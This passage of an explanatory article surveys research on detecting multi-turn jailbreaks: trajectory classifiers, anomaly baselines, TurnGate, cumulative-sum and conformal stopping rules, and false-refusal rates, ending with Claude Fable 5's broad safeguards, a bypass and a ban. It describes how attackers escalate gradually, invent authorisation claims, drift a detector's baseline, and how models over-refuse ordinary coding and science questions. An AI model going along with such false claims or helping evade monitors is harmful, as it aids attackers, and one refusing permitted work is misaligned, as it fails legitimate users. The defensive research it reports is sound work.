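A conversation that goes from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and on to (6, 8) has a path length of 10, a displacement of 10 and a directness of 1. If it goes to (3, 4) and back to (0, 0), the path length is still 10 but the directness is 0. Other measurements track how individual numbers in the list change over time, such as how long a number keeps falling or whether its extreme values come early or late. Ozmen and Majumdar calculated all these measurements for the user's messages, the model's replies and the two together, and trained simple classifiers to predict which attacks had succeeded.

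The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.99, almost entirely because successful attacks were shorter than failed ones. The attacking program stopped when it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, whereas every failed attack ran to the limit of eight, so a classifier could get nearly every case right by counting turns. Removing the number of turns from the data made no difference, because path length also grows with every message and gave the classifiers the same signal.

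To remove this advantage, the researchers kept only the attacks that lasted at least six turns and used only the first six turns of each. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, with little difference between the embeddings and the word counts. About 30% of the conversations the classifiers flagged were successful attacks, compared with 22% of all the conversations in the test. Only about 640 of the roughly 5,200 successful attacks lasted long enough to be included, so the result applies only to the slower ones.

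The researchers then hid the later turns to see how early the signal appeared. They compared their classifier with Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta.

| Turns available | AUC from the shape of the conversation | AUC for Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | Not reported |
| 2 | 0.61 | Not reported |

An AUC of 0.61 after two turns is a weak signal, but it comes at least four turns before any of these attacks succeeded. The comparison with Llama Guard is uneven because that model labels content as safe or unsafe and wasn't trained to predict whether an attack will work. It could recognise every conversation in the test as an attack and still score 0.50.

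Ozmen and Majumdar compared successful attacks with failed ones, using only one attack method, and included no benign conversations. Their experiment therefore gives no false refusal rate for ordinary users, and a nursing student's questions might follow the same kind of path as either type of attack. A service might still use such a signal to decide which suspicious conversations need attention first, after another detector has found them.

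Conversation length matters for any baseline, though. In Hu and colleagues' test set, conversations ranged from 2 to 102 messages, with a median of 8. If attacks and benign conversations differ in length, a detector can appear to recognise manipulation when it is mostly distinguishing conversations by length. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without equalising the lengths of the conversations.

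### Does unusual mean harmful?

Anomaly detection works only to the extent that attacks are more unusual than what innocent people write. Zhang and colleagues' detailed results allow a direct test of this, because they include cases that use the outlier score without a guard model. The threshold stopped 5% of benign conversations, and the system had to decide before seeing the reply. An attack counted as missed if its first malicious message got through.

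The outlier score alone missed between 23% and 45% of attacks in four synthetic sets, and 73% and 77% in two sets based on human-written attacks. Stopping conversations at random would miss about 95%, so unusual messages are more likely to be malicious. But most of the human attackers' first malicious messages looked ordinary enough to pass.

Guard models trained to recognise harmful requests did little better on the human attacks than the outlier score, which uses only a file of benign messages. In the set where the outlier score missed 76.7% of attacks, Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard missed between 70% and 85%. With only 86 attacks in that set, these differences could easily be due to chance.

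Some of the gap between synthetic and human attacks may come from the baseline. The language model that wrote the synthetic benign conversations had instructions to ask clear and concise questions, so anything devious would stand out. WildChat's users wrote whatever they liked, so an attack is more likely to resemble something in that baseline. The human attackers may also have been subtler. Both the attacks and the benign conversations changed between the tests, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

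Some unusual users are innocent, such as people who defend computers against attack. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was responding to a break-in when its main cloud-based model refused to analyse the forensic data. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that the refusal delayed the response. The model's existing safeguards caused the refusal, not a baseline. But few people paste evidence from a break-in into a chatbot, so a baseline of general conversation could easily lead to the same mistake.

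Attackers often write like everyone else. Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, studied prompt logs and other files from people who used AI coding tools for hacking and fraud. The hackers had accidentally exposed these files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) reports finding no sophisticated encoding or tricks. Usually, the user just claimed to have permission and the model complied.

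Common versions of this claim were that the user owned the equipment, was taking part in a hacking competition, or was looking for flaws under a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays people to report them. Many honest users write the same things. One workspace that Talos examined belonged to an apparently legitimate bug bounty researcher and listed the systems that the programme allowed people to test. In other cases, Talos couldn't tell whether somebody was working for a client or had made up a story to persuade the model. A detector that has only the conversation is even less likely to be able to tell.

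Comparing later messages with the opening of a conversation would also miss some cases in the logs. One user began by asking for a tool to test the defences of a home network, and only later messages revealed that the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. The conversation was about flooding networks with traffic from the start, so its subject hardly changed. The model objected only after it had written the basic tool. Another user stored a claim of blanket authorisation in the model's long-term memory, where it applied to every later session. Others split a task across several sessions, so each session contained little for a detector to find.

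One exchange does fit a pattern from the table of measurements. The operator of a bulk email project wanted to email people who hadn't signed up, and the model described the plan as close to phishing. When the operator claimed that these people were former users of the site, the model dropped its objection. A detector that looked for a new justification after an objection could have flagged this exchange, but it could also flag honest customers who correct a misunderstanding.

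Cisco Talos had only the files of people who made mistakes, and more careful attackers may use more elaborate methods. Cisco Talos also didn't report how often each approach appeared or failed. The report is still useful evidence about real misuse, because most jailbreak studies rely on attacks written for a test. Plain language was often enough to get past the safeguards, so these users had no reason to write anything that would look strange.

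### When the baseline goes wrong

A baseline becomes less accurate as ordinary use changes, unless it is updated. A new disease in the news or a new feature in the chatbot can produce thousands of harmless messages unlike any recorded before. Denning addressed this by continually updating the profiles. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* proposes retraining its request classifier every month on records from the live service, so that it learns new wordings without hand-written rules.

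The same framework watches the share of sessions that set off a check, and raises an alert when the share rises significantly above its usual level. If the usual share is p₀ and the share among n recent sessions is p, the standard test is:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Suppose 2% of sessions normally set off a check, and today 260 out of 10,000 do. The z-score is then 4.3, well above the roughly 2.3 needed for an alert at the framework's 1% significance level. The framework treats this as a sign of a coordinated attack, but a school assignment or an outdated baseline could have the same effect. Somebody has to read a sample of the flagged sessions to find the cause. A large service would also need to set a minimum increase for alerts, because with a million sessions, a rise from 2% to 2.04% would trigger one.

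Updating the baseline from live traffic can also add attacks that nobody noticed. Sheta and colleagues found attacks even in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations. Conf-Guard gives some protection by averaging the distance to five neighbours. Suppose an attack message is at a distance of 10 from every benign message, so its score is 10. One identical message in the baseline reduces the score to 8, and three reduce it to 4. Five reduce it to 0, so an attacker who gets the same message accepted five times makes it look perfectly normal.

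If k were raised to 50, the attacker would need 50 copies, but the beekeeper would also need 50 similar messages in the baseline. It works better to remove near-duplicates, limit how many messages any one account contributes, and run a guard model over new material before adding it. However, the guard model will remove only the attacks it recognises, and the baseline is supposed to help catch the ones it misses.

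A patient attacker could also use gradual manipulation against the detector instead of the model, by moving the baseline on purpose. If the service adds every accepted message to the baseline, the attacker can send a batch of messages just inside the threshold, wait for the next update, and send another batch slightly further out. Each update makes the next batch look normal.

Comparing each new baseline only with the previous one would miss a gradual shift, just as measuring the distance between successive messages misses slow escalation. The operator can keep an old copy of the baseline unchanged and measure how far the current one has moved from it. They can also score a fixed set of known attacks against every update and reject any update that makes those attacks look more ordinary. Real changes in what people talk about will move the baseline too, so a person still has to look at the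 messages that moved it.

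## When should a conversation be stopped?

A detector that follows a conversation scores the risk at every turn, so the service needs a rule for when to act on those scores. A service that stops conversations too early may refuse a chemistry student who was only going to ask about homework. If it waits one turn too long, the user already has the harmful answer, and refusing the next message achieves little.

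### The first turn that would enable harm

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, define the right moment as the first turn at which the model's reply would complete the information that a capable person needs to carry out a harmful aim. They call this turn t*:

t* = the smallest t for which Suff(conversation up to and including reply t, g) = 1

Here g is the harmful aim, and Suff is 1 if the information is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. If the conversation never reaches that point, t* is infinite, as it is for every benign conversation.

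By this definition, the right moment to stop depends on the model's replies. Two users could send the same four messages, but if one gets general safety advice and the other gets exact quantities, only the second conversation has reached t*. TurnGate, Shen and colleagues' monitor, therefore reads each reply after the model writes it and decides whether to release it, so it isn't a pre-response check.

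The definition is hard to apply exactly. A trained chemist needs fewer answers than a beginner, so the same conversation could have a different t* for each. Shen and colleagues treat their labels as estimates for this reason and because the labels also depend on the choice of judge.

To get the labels, the team started from 400 harmful requests and 400 benign ones, half about chemistry and half about cybersecurity. They generated 20 conversations from each request, for a total of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign conversations. An automated attacker pursued each harmful aim through innocent-looking questions and tried another route when the target model refused. After each reply, a language model judged whether the attacker now had enough information. If so, the conversation ended and that turn became t*. A second model checked that the information was sufficient at that turn but not one turn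 earlier. The benign conversations used similar technical vocabulary for harmless purposes, which makes them hard negatives.

TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba. Its developers first trained it on single turns labeled "pass" or "block", then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards and penalties. They rewarded TurnGate for passing turns before t* and for blocking at t*. They penalized it for missing t*, for blocking a harmful conversation too early and for blocking a benign one at all.

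The test conversations came from 60 harmful and 60 benign requests that the team had kept out of training:

| Monitor | Stopped at t* | Stopped earlier | Missed | Benign conversations stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 16.0% |
| Same model, trained on labels for whole conversations | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 39.1% |
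| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the replies too | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% | 13.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the harmful conversations in time, but about half of those stops came early. Judging from the partial credit Shen and colleagues give for early stops, these came, on average, a little under halfway to t*. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of missed attacks by about 20 percentage points, raising the share stopped early by roughly 13 points and the share stopped at the right turn by roughly 7.

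It's debatable how much it matters if a real attack is stopped early, since the attacker loses only harmless answers. Stopping early harms innocent users who have asked the same questions up to that point, and the last column of the table already includes them. An operator could reasonably ignore the difference between the first two columns and look at the last two.

GPT-5.2 missed far more attacks when it could read the replies than when it saw only the user's messages, though it also stopped half as many benign conversations. These results don't isolate the value of reading the replies, because the two versions had different instructions and neither had TurnGate's training on labelled turns.

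The timing of a false alarm can be arbitrary. In one benign test conversation, a user asked three academic questions about the sociology of cross-border drug trafficking. Qwen3Guard stopped the conversation at the first question. GPT-5.2 stopped it at the second when it read only the user's messages, and at the third when it also read the replies. TurnGate let all three questions through.

TurnGate did worse on subjects it hadn't trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. Attackers who could adapt to its refusals achieved 26% of their aims after one round and just under 68% after five.

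### Combining the scores from several turns

A check that runs before the AI system answers can't include the reply that would complete the harm. The decision to stop must be based on the scores available so far, which can be combined in several ways.

The service could stop the conversation when the latest score crosses a threshold. Using the highest score so far gives the same result in a live service, because the first score to cross the threshold is also the highest so far. The two rules differ only if the conversation continues after an alarm or is judged after it ends. Sheta and colleagues chose the highest score for their gradient-based detector because one successful jailbreak turn counts as a failure of the safeguard, however harmless the other turns are.

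If a conversation is stopped at the first flagged message, every turn is another chance for a false alarm. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), a comparison method using this rule flagged all the harmful conversations in one collection, but also all the benign ones. The paper's own detector flagged 51% of the benign conversations when it scored each message alone and 22% when it also used the user's earlier messages, and with those it missed slightly fewer attacks. Better scores can therefore make the rule usable, but it still treats one suspicious message the same as ten.

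A moving average reduces the effect of a single odd message. However, Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that a weighted average can never exceed the highest score in it. If the threshold is 0.7 and every message scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after four messages and still 0.5 after 20, so repeated attempts never raise an alarm.

Corll's alternative starts with the highest score and adds to it:

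score = highest score + 0.45 × share of messages with a score above 0 + bonuses

The bonuses cover signs such as rising scores, repeated requests and a mixture of suspicious tactics. The four messages now score 0.5 + 0.45 × 1, or 0.95, so the system blocks the request. If only the last of four messages matches a pattern, with a score of 0.3, the total is 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25, or about 0.41, and the system allows the request.

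The system caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 benign conversations, nearly all of them from WildChat. But its scores come from a list of suspicious phrases, and Corll assembled most of the attacks from sentences in the categories that the list covers. The system caught none of the attacks in two other collections, where the attackers used innocuous language. Every score was zero, so no rule for combining the scores could have detected those attacks.

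The choice of 0.45 also strongly affects how many attacks are caught. When Corll raised this number from 0.375 to 0.4, the share caught rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, because many attacks consisted entirely of messages that scored 0.3, and at 0.4 their total just reached the threshold of 0.7.

### Adding up small signs of risk

A cumulative sum adds up the amount by which each score exceeds an ordinary level. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for industrial inspection, where a machine may drift out of adjustment without producing any single part that is obviously wrong. If x is the new risk score and k is the allowance for ordinary conversation, the update is:

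S = max(0, S + x − k)

S starts at 0, and the service stops the conversation when S reaches the alarm level. The numbers below are invented, with k set to 0.3 and the alarm level to 0.5.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Attack: S | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 | **0.60** | stopped |
| Benign: score | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
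| Benign: S | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The attack triggers the alarm at turn 5, although none of its scores reaches 0.7. The benign conversation contains one fairly suspicious message, but the messages after it bring the sum back down.

A threshold of 0.55 on the latest score would also have stopped this attack at turn 5 and let the benign user continue. But it would stop anyone who sent a single message scoring 0.6, which would raise the cumulative sum only to 0.3. A blatant request can still set off the cumulative sum's alarm by itself, since a score of 0.8 or more adds at least 0.5.

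S can't fall below zero, so an attacker can't offset later suspicious messages by opening with 20 harmless ones. But harmless messages between the suspicious ones do lower S, and an attacker whose messages all score 0.29 will never raise it.

An operator can use benign conversations to set both k and the alarm level. If benign messages on the service score 0.2 on average, k should be somewhat higher than 0.2. If k were exactly 0.2, the ups and downs would cancel out over time, but S can't go below zero, so chance alone would eventually push it over any alarm level in a long enough conversation. To set the alarm level, the operator can run the rule on a second group of benign conversations, as long as real ones, and record the highest value of S in each. If the operator is willing to stop 1% of benign conversations, the alarm level should be one that only 1% of these values reach.

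*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a cumulative sum in a check that runs before the model responds. After each user message, the detector converts the internal activations of an open-weight model into a risk score. It adds up the logits of these scores, with k set to the average logit in benign conversations.

When the sum is high but still below the alarm level, the detector samples messages from known attacks and predicts how they would change the model's internal state over three more turns. It does the same with benign messages. If the sum would rise much further with the attack messages than with the benign ones, the detector raises the alarm immediately.

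On the main test set, the full system caught 88.7% of attacks and flagged 7.9% of benign conversations. Without the cumulative sum, it caught 93.8% of attacks but flagged 13.8% of benign conversations. Without the simulation, it caught 75.4% of attacks and flagged 10.2% of benign conversations.

Yan and colleagues measure timing by "detection lead", the number of turns between the alarm and the first harmful reply. The full system's average lead was 1.11 turns, and removing the cumulative sum increased it to 1.49. An earlier alarm counts as better under this measure, but Shen and colleagues count a stop before t* as a partial failure. A detector that stopped every conversation at the first message would have the longest possible lead, so the measure means little without a false refusal rate. The 7.9% rate may also not hold for real users, because GPT-4o wrote the benign conversations to match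 the attacks in topic and approximate length, and the attacks averaged about five turns.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Unlike these rules, Conf-Guard, by Zhang and colleagues, guarantees under certain conditions that the system will stop a given share of attacks. It uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from a set of examples without assuming that the scores follow a particular statistical distribution.

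Unlike the risk scores above, Conf-Guard's score is lower when the danger is higher. One version of the score is the negative logarithm of a guard model's probability that a message or reply is part of a jailbreak. A probability of 0.9 gives a score of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The system stops the conversation at the first turn where the score is at or below a threshold, λ. Raising λ makes the system stricter.

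To choose λ, the developer needs a calibration set of attack conversations. Each has a label for the turn at which the model first gave a jailbroken reply. The system stops an attack in time if it acts before the user sees that reply. If there are n attacks and the developer wants to stop a share γ of future ones, λ is the lowest threshold that satisfies:

number of calibration attacks stopped in time ≥ (n + 1) × γ

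Suppose a developer has 60 attacks and a target of 90%. Since (60 + 1) × 0.9 is 54.9, the threshold must stop at least 55 of them in time. For each attack, the developer finds the lowest score up to and including the turn with the first jailbroken reply. They sort these scores from lowest to highest and use the 55th as the threshold. If the 55th were, say, 1.2, the system would stop any conversation whose score fell to 1.2 or below, meaning a jailbreak probability of about 30% or more.

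With a target of 99%, the calculation gives 61 × 0.99, or 60.39, which is rounded up to 61. The threshold would have to stop 61 attacks, but there are only 60, so the method sets λ to infinity and the system stops every conversation before the first reply. The developer would need at least 99 attacks to avoid this, and with exactly 99, the threshold would have to stop all of them in time.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem is:

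P(the system stops a new attack in time) ≥ γ

It requires the developer to choose the scoring method without using the calibration attacks. It also requires the new attack and the calibration attacks to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the same conversations is equally likely. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a developer who hires attackers at random from a fixed pool. The messages within a conversation don't have to be exchangeable, so an attacker can still escalate from one turn to the next.

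Exchangeability also explains why the formula uses n + 1. If we rank the new attack with the 60 old ones by each attack's lowest score, it is equally likely to land in any of the 61 places. The threshold catches it if it lands in the first 55, and the chance of that is 55/61, or 90.2%. With 54 instead of 55, the chance would be 88.5%, below the target.

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. The share of attacks stopped by a threshold calibrated on 60 attacks would typically differ from that average by about four percentage points. Calibrating on more attacks reduces this variation. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, 60 attacks gave results close to those from the full set of 416.

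The theorem covers only attacks, so it doesn't limit how many benign conversations the system stops. A system that stopped every conversation would satisfy it. Conf-Guard's usefulness therefore depends on how well the score separates attacks from benign conversations.

The developer can use any score calculated from the conversation so far, including a cumulative sum with its sign reversed. This method could therefore also set the alarm level for the rule in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues combine guard models with a measure of how far a message lies from its nearest benign neighbours. They either add the two scores, stop the conversation when either score crosses its threshold, or stop it only when both do. Requiring both makes attacks easier to miss, so each threshold needs a stricter target. For the combined rule to stop 90% of attacks, each threshold must stop 95%.

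### Deciding before the reply

In the pre-response version, the system must act at the first malicious message instead of the first jailbroken reply, so the developer labels that message in each calibration attack. The theorem then guarantees that, for at least a share γ of attacks, the model doesn't answer the first malicious message.

The right moment to stop a conversation can come before the user asks for something plainly harmful. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks about famous sporting rivalries and then about clever or unorthodox ways in which teams and fans have unsettled their opponents. The model mentions fireworks outside a visiting team's hotel and a coach who turned off the hot water in the visitors' changing room. The labels mark both the second message and this reply as part of a jailbreak, and Conf-Guard stops the conversation there. Four other detectors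 act only at turn 5, when the user asks about spreading fabricated private information.

The user was an automated attacker, so stopping early did no harm in this case. But a sports fan could easily ask the same second question, and the reply would hardly enable serious harm as Shen and colleagues define it. Zhang and colleagues had people check a tenth of the attack conversations in three of their six test sets, and the reviewers agreed with 95.5% of the labels. This agreement is good evidence that the labels are consistent, but a detector can still get full credit for stopping a conversation well before anything dangerous happens.

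The table gives the share of attacks in which the first malicious message got through, with the system set to stop 5% of benign conversations. In the "compliant" test sets, the target model had instructions that made it easier to jailbreak. The last column shows results for WildGuard, the best single guard model in every row.

| Source of the attacks | Number of attacks | Missed by Conf-Guard | Missed by WildGuard |
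|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 208 | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT models, compliant | 208 | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini models | 208 | 11.1% | 11.5% |
| Gemini models, compliant | 208 | 11.5% | 12.0% |
| People | 86 | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| People, compliant | 89 | 58.4% | 69.7% |

On each of the four synthetic sets, Conf-Guard caught one more attack than WildGuard. On the human-written attacks, it caught seven and ten more, but still missed well over half of them. The best version based on WildGuard missed about a third of the human-written attacks even when it stopped 15% of benign conversations.

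These misses don't contradict the theorem. To stop only 5% of benign conversations, the system had to set a target of stopping 25.5% of attacks in one of the human-written sets and 37.5% in the other. It met both targets, but a guarantee of stopping a quarter of attacks would reassure few operators. With a target of 90%, the guarantee would still hold, but the system would stop many more innocent users.

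GPT-4.1, prompted to act as a judge, did better than Conf-Guard in one of the pre-response tests. On the human-written attacks against the ordinary target model, GPT-4.1 missed 26.7% of attacks and stopped 14.0% of benign conversations, while Conf-Guard missed 40.7% and stopped 12.8%. The test included 86 benign conversations, so GPT-4.1 stopped only one more of them than Conf-Guard did, which probably doesn't explain why it missed 12 fewer attacks.

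Conf-Guard did better in the other five pre-response comparisons. On the synthetic sets, neither system stopped any benign conversations, but GPT-4.1 missed 45% to 77% of attacks, while Conf-Guard missed 9% to 25%. GPT-4.1 gave only a yes or no in these tests, so an operator couldn't have adjusted a threshold to catch more attacks.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the system on new kinds of attack, calibrating it on 10 attack strategies and testing it on three others, including Crescendo. The system still met its targets in most cases but sometimes fell short, for example when it used Llama Prompt Guard 2. The same Gemini model wrote the attacks in both groups, so an unfamiliar technique from a human attacker could cause a larger shortfall.

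An operator who worries more about innocent users can use a method that limits false alarms instead. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one that Sadhuka and colleagues developed in 2025 to tell a model's successful attempts at a task from its failures. Applied to jailbreaks, it would compare how likely the scores so far are in an attack with how likely they are in a benign conversation:

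M = probability of these scores in an attack / probability of these scores in a benign conversation

If the service stops a conversation when M reaches 1/α, it will stop at most a share α of benign conversations, however long they last. For a limit of 5%, the threshold is 20. If every new score is twice as likely in an attack as in a benign conversation, M goes 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and passes the threshold at turn 5. In practice the operator has to estimate these probabilities from examples, which weakens the guarantee. The method also doesn't limit the share of attacks missed, whereas Conf-Guard doesn't limit false refusals.

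### After the alarm

A conversation can continue after an alarm. The system in *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) answers normally when the risk is low, answers under extra safety constraints when the risk is medium, and refuses when the risk is high. Its risk score combines a rating of the latest message with judgments of the earlier conversation and the model's previous reply. The score rises further if the risk hasn't fallen for three turns in a row.

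But once THRD refuses a message, it refuses every later message in that conversation without checking it. Ma and colleagues argue that later messages are probably part of the same attack, and that checking them would give the attacker more chances to find wording that works. They accept that this makes mistaken refusals permanent, and recommend the design for services where missing an attack is worse than refusing an innocent user.

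THRD was tested on two small open-weight models with two automated multi-turn attacks. Without a defence, 73% to 100% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% to 4.0% with THRD. In over 70% of the attacks, THRD needed at least two turns to detect the problem.

THRD increased refusals of harmless questions by 2.8 percentage points on both models, to 12.4% on one and 18.8% on the other. These figures come from XSTest, a collection of single questions that sound dangerous, so they don't measure the effect of making refusals permanent. The false alarms were mainly caused by individual words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. A programmer who asked that question halfway through a long debugging session could lose the rest of the conversation.

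## How many legitimate users are stopped, and what happens to them?

The number of legitimate users a service stops depends on both how accurate the detector is and how rare attacks are. Test results don't show the effect of rarity because researchers usually include a much higher proportion of attacks in a test set than a real service receives.

### What a flag means when attacks are rare

Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on the share of attacks the detector catches (r), the false refusal rate (f) and the base rate of attacks (b):

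precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The detector by Hu and colleagues, which compares summaries of messages, caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged 2.8% of benign conversations. The last column below applies those rates to a hypothetical service where 100 of every million conversations are attacks.

| | Test set | Invented service |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 14,038 | 1,000,000 |
| Attacks | 5,856 (42%) | 100 (0.01%) |
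| Attacks caught | about 5,393 | about 92 |
| Benign conversations flagged | about 229 | about 28,000 |
| Flags that are right | 95.9% | 0.3% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but on the hypothetical service only about one flag in 300 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false refusal rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 conversations.

A flag is still evidence, because a flagged conversation on this service has a 0.33% chance of being an attack, 33 times the 0.01% chance for a conversation picked at random. That makes a flagged conversation worth a closer look, though a flag alone is a poor reason to ban somebody.

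Stopping every flagged conversation can make sense if the possible harm is severe enough. The hypothetical service stops about 304 innocent conversations for each attack it catches, so stopping them all is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than about 304 times as much harm as a wrongful stop. Help with a biological weapon would easily meet that standard, but a rude poem wouldn't. This calculation somewhat overstates the detector's benefit, because an attacker who is stopped can try again with different wording.

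### Why false alarms fall on the same people

A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of benign messages would stop about 2% of 20-message conversations if its mistakes were independent, but mistakes within a conversation are related because the messages share a writer and usually a subject. A detector that reads the history also rereads the same text at every turn. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that a user who goes back to Fable after a block may trigger the same safeguard again, because the original request is still in the conversation.

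Suppose 10,000 people each send 20 benign messages in one conversation, and the detector wrongly flags 200 of the 200,000 messages. If the mistakes fall at random, about 198 people get a false alarm, nearly all of them only once. If the mistakes all fall on 100 security engineers, each message from an engineer has a 10% chance of a false alarm, and about 88 of the engineers get at least one. The false refusal rate per conversation drops from 2% to 0.9%, even though the engineers can hardly use the service.

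### Who resembles an attacker?

People who defend computers work with the same code as the people who attack computers. A doctor treating an overdose has to ask how much of a drug is fatal. A thriller writer wants a poisoning to sound plausible, and an attacker may pretend to be writing a novel. When the model refuses a harmless request, the user will often rephrase it, as attackers also do.

In biology, the same work can be both useful and dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Another is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which researchers developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers use this overlap to pass off dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

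Benign conversations that resemble attacks, called hard negatives, trigger false alarms far more often than ordinary traffic does. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, for example, wrongly flagged about a quarter of graduate-level chemistry questions but barely raised the refusal rate in general traffic.

Claude Fable 5 showed the same contrast. Vals AI, a company that tests models, first let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused, then recalculated the scores with every refusal counted as a failure. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the recalculation barely changed Fable 5's overall score, which went from 75.14% to 74.92%. But its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank dropped from second to 94th. The safeguards must therefore have stopped Fable 5 on at least 37% of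 those questions, and on more if Opus got some of them wrong.

An average can hide differences between languages and dialects in the same way. A guard model trained on few examples of a dialect may misclassify its slang as a threat. Suppose 95% of a service's traffic is in English, with a false refusal rate of 0.1%, and 5% is in another language, with a rate of 2%. The overall rate is only about 0.2%, even though speakers of the second language are wrongly refused 20 times as often as English speakers. Operators need to measure each language separately to find this gap. Anthropic's announcements of its August biology update and of Fable 5.1 break down the drop in false alarms by subject but not by language.

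### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It uses the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of security organisations could use, so Anthropic relied on safeguards to keep the public from using the model's hacking and biology skills. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards.

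The classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, which Anthropic published after the launch:

| Category | Examples | Intended result on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access |
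| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs, responding to break-ins, reverse engineering malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

"Dual use" work is useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a precaution, and this safety margin covers much of the third category and some of the fourth. The categories can also be hard to separate. For example, a defender who wants to know what a piece of malware does may paste in exactly the same code as an attacker who wants to fix a bug in it.

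Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5. It had found that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and might give someone developing a weapon capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Building a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who only wanted the model for coding, so Anthropic chose to release it with a very broad classifier and narrow the classifier later.

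At launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a safeguard triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false refusal rate. It also averages across all users, and a biologist could expect a block in almost every session.

Understanding AI reported that the journalist who lost access to Fable 5 for asking what protein is got a normal answer to the same question by the time the article appeared. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a bug report about a session in which the user had typed only "hello!", and another about help with a security architect's résumé. Anthropic's checks cover files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's message, which could explain some blocks that look absurd. But the user who typed "hello!" reported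 that the model hadn't read any files or used any tools.

Security researchers had more serious complaints. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that simple tasks such as analysing code set off the filters, which the researchers thought were reacting to keywords. Anthropic's classifiers are trained models rather than word lists, but such models can still learn to rely too heavily on certain words.

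### The bypass, the ban and the new classifier

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and, on June 12, imposed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

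Anthropic's tests suggested that the bypass was minor. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model that Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic argues that a safety margin is partly meant for such bypasses. If the service blocks many harmless requests around the dangerous ones, an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material.

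*100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reported that about 100 cybersecurity leaders called on the government to lift the ban. They argued that it took a tool away from defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its GLM-5.2 model.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more ordinary coding. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, the new classifier caused more false alarms for programmers and added very little safety.

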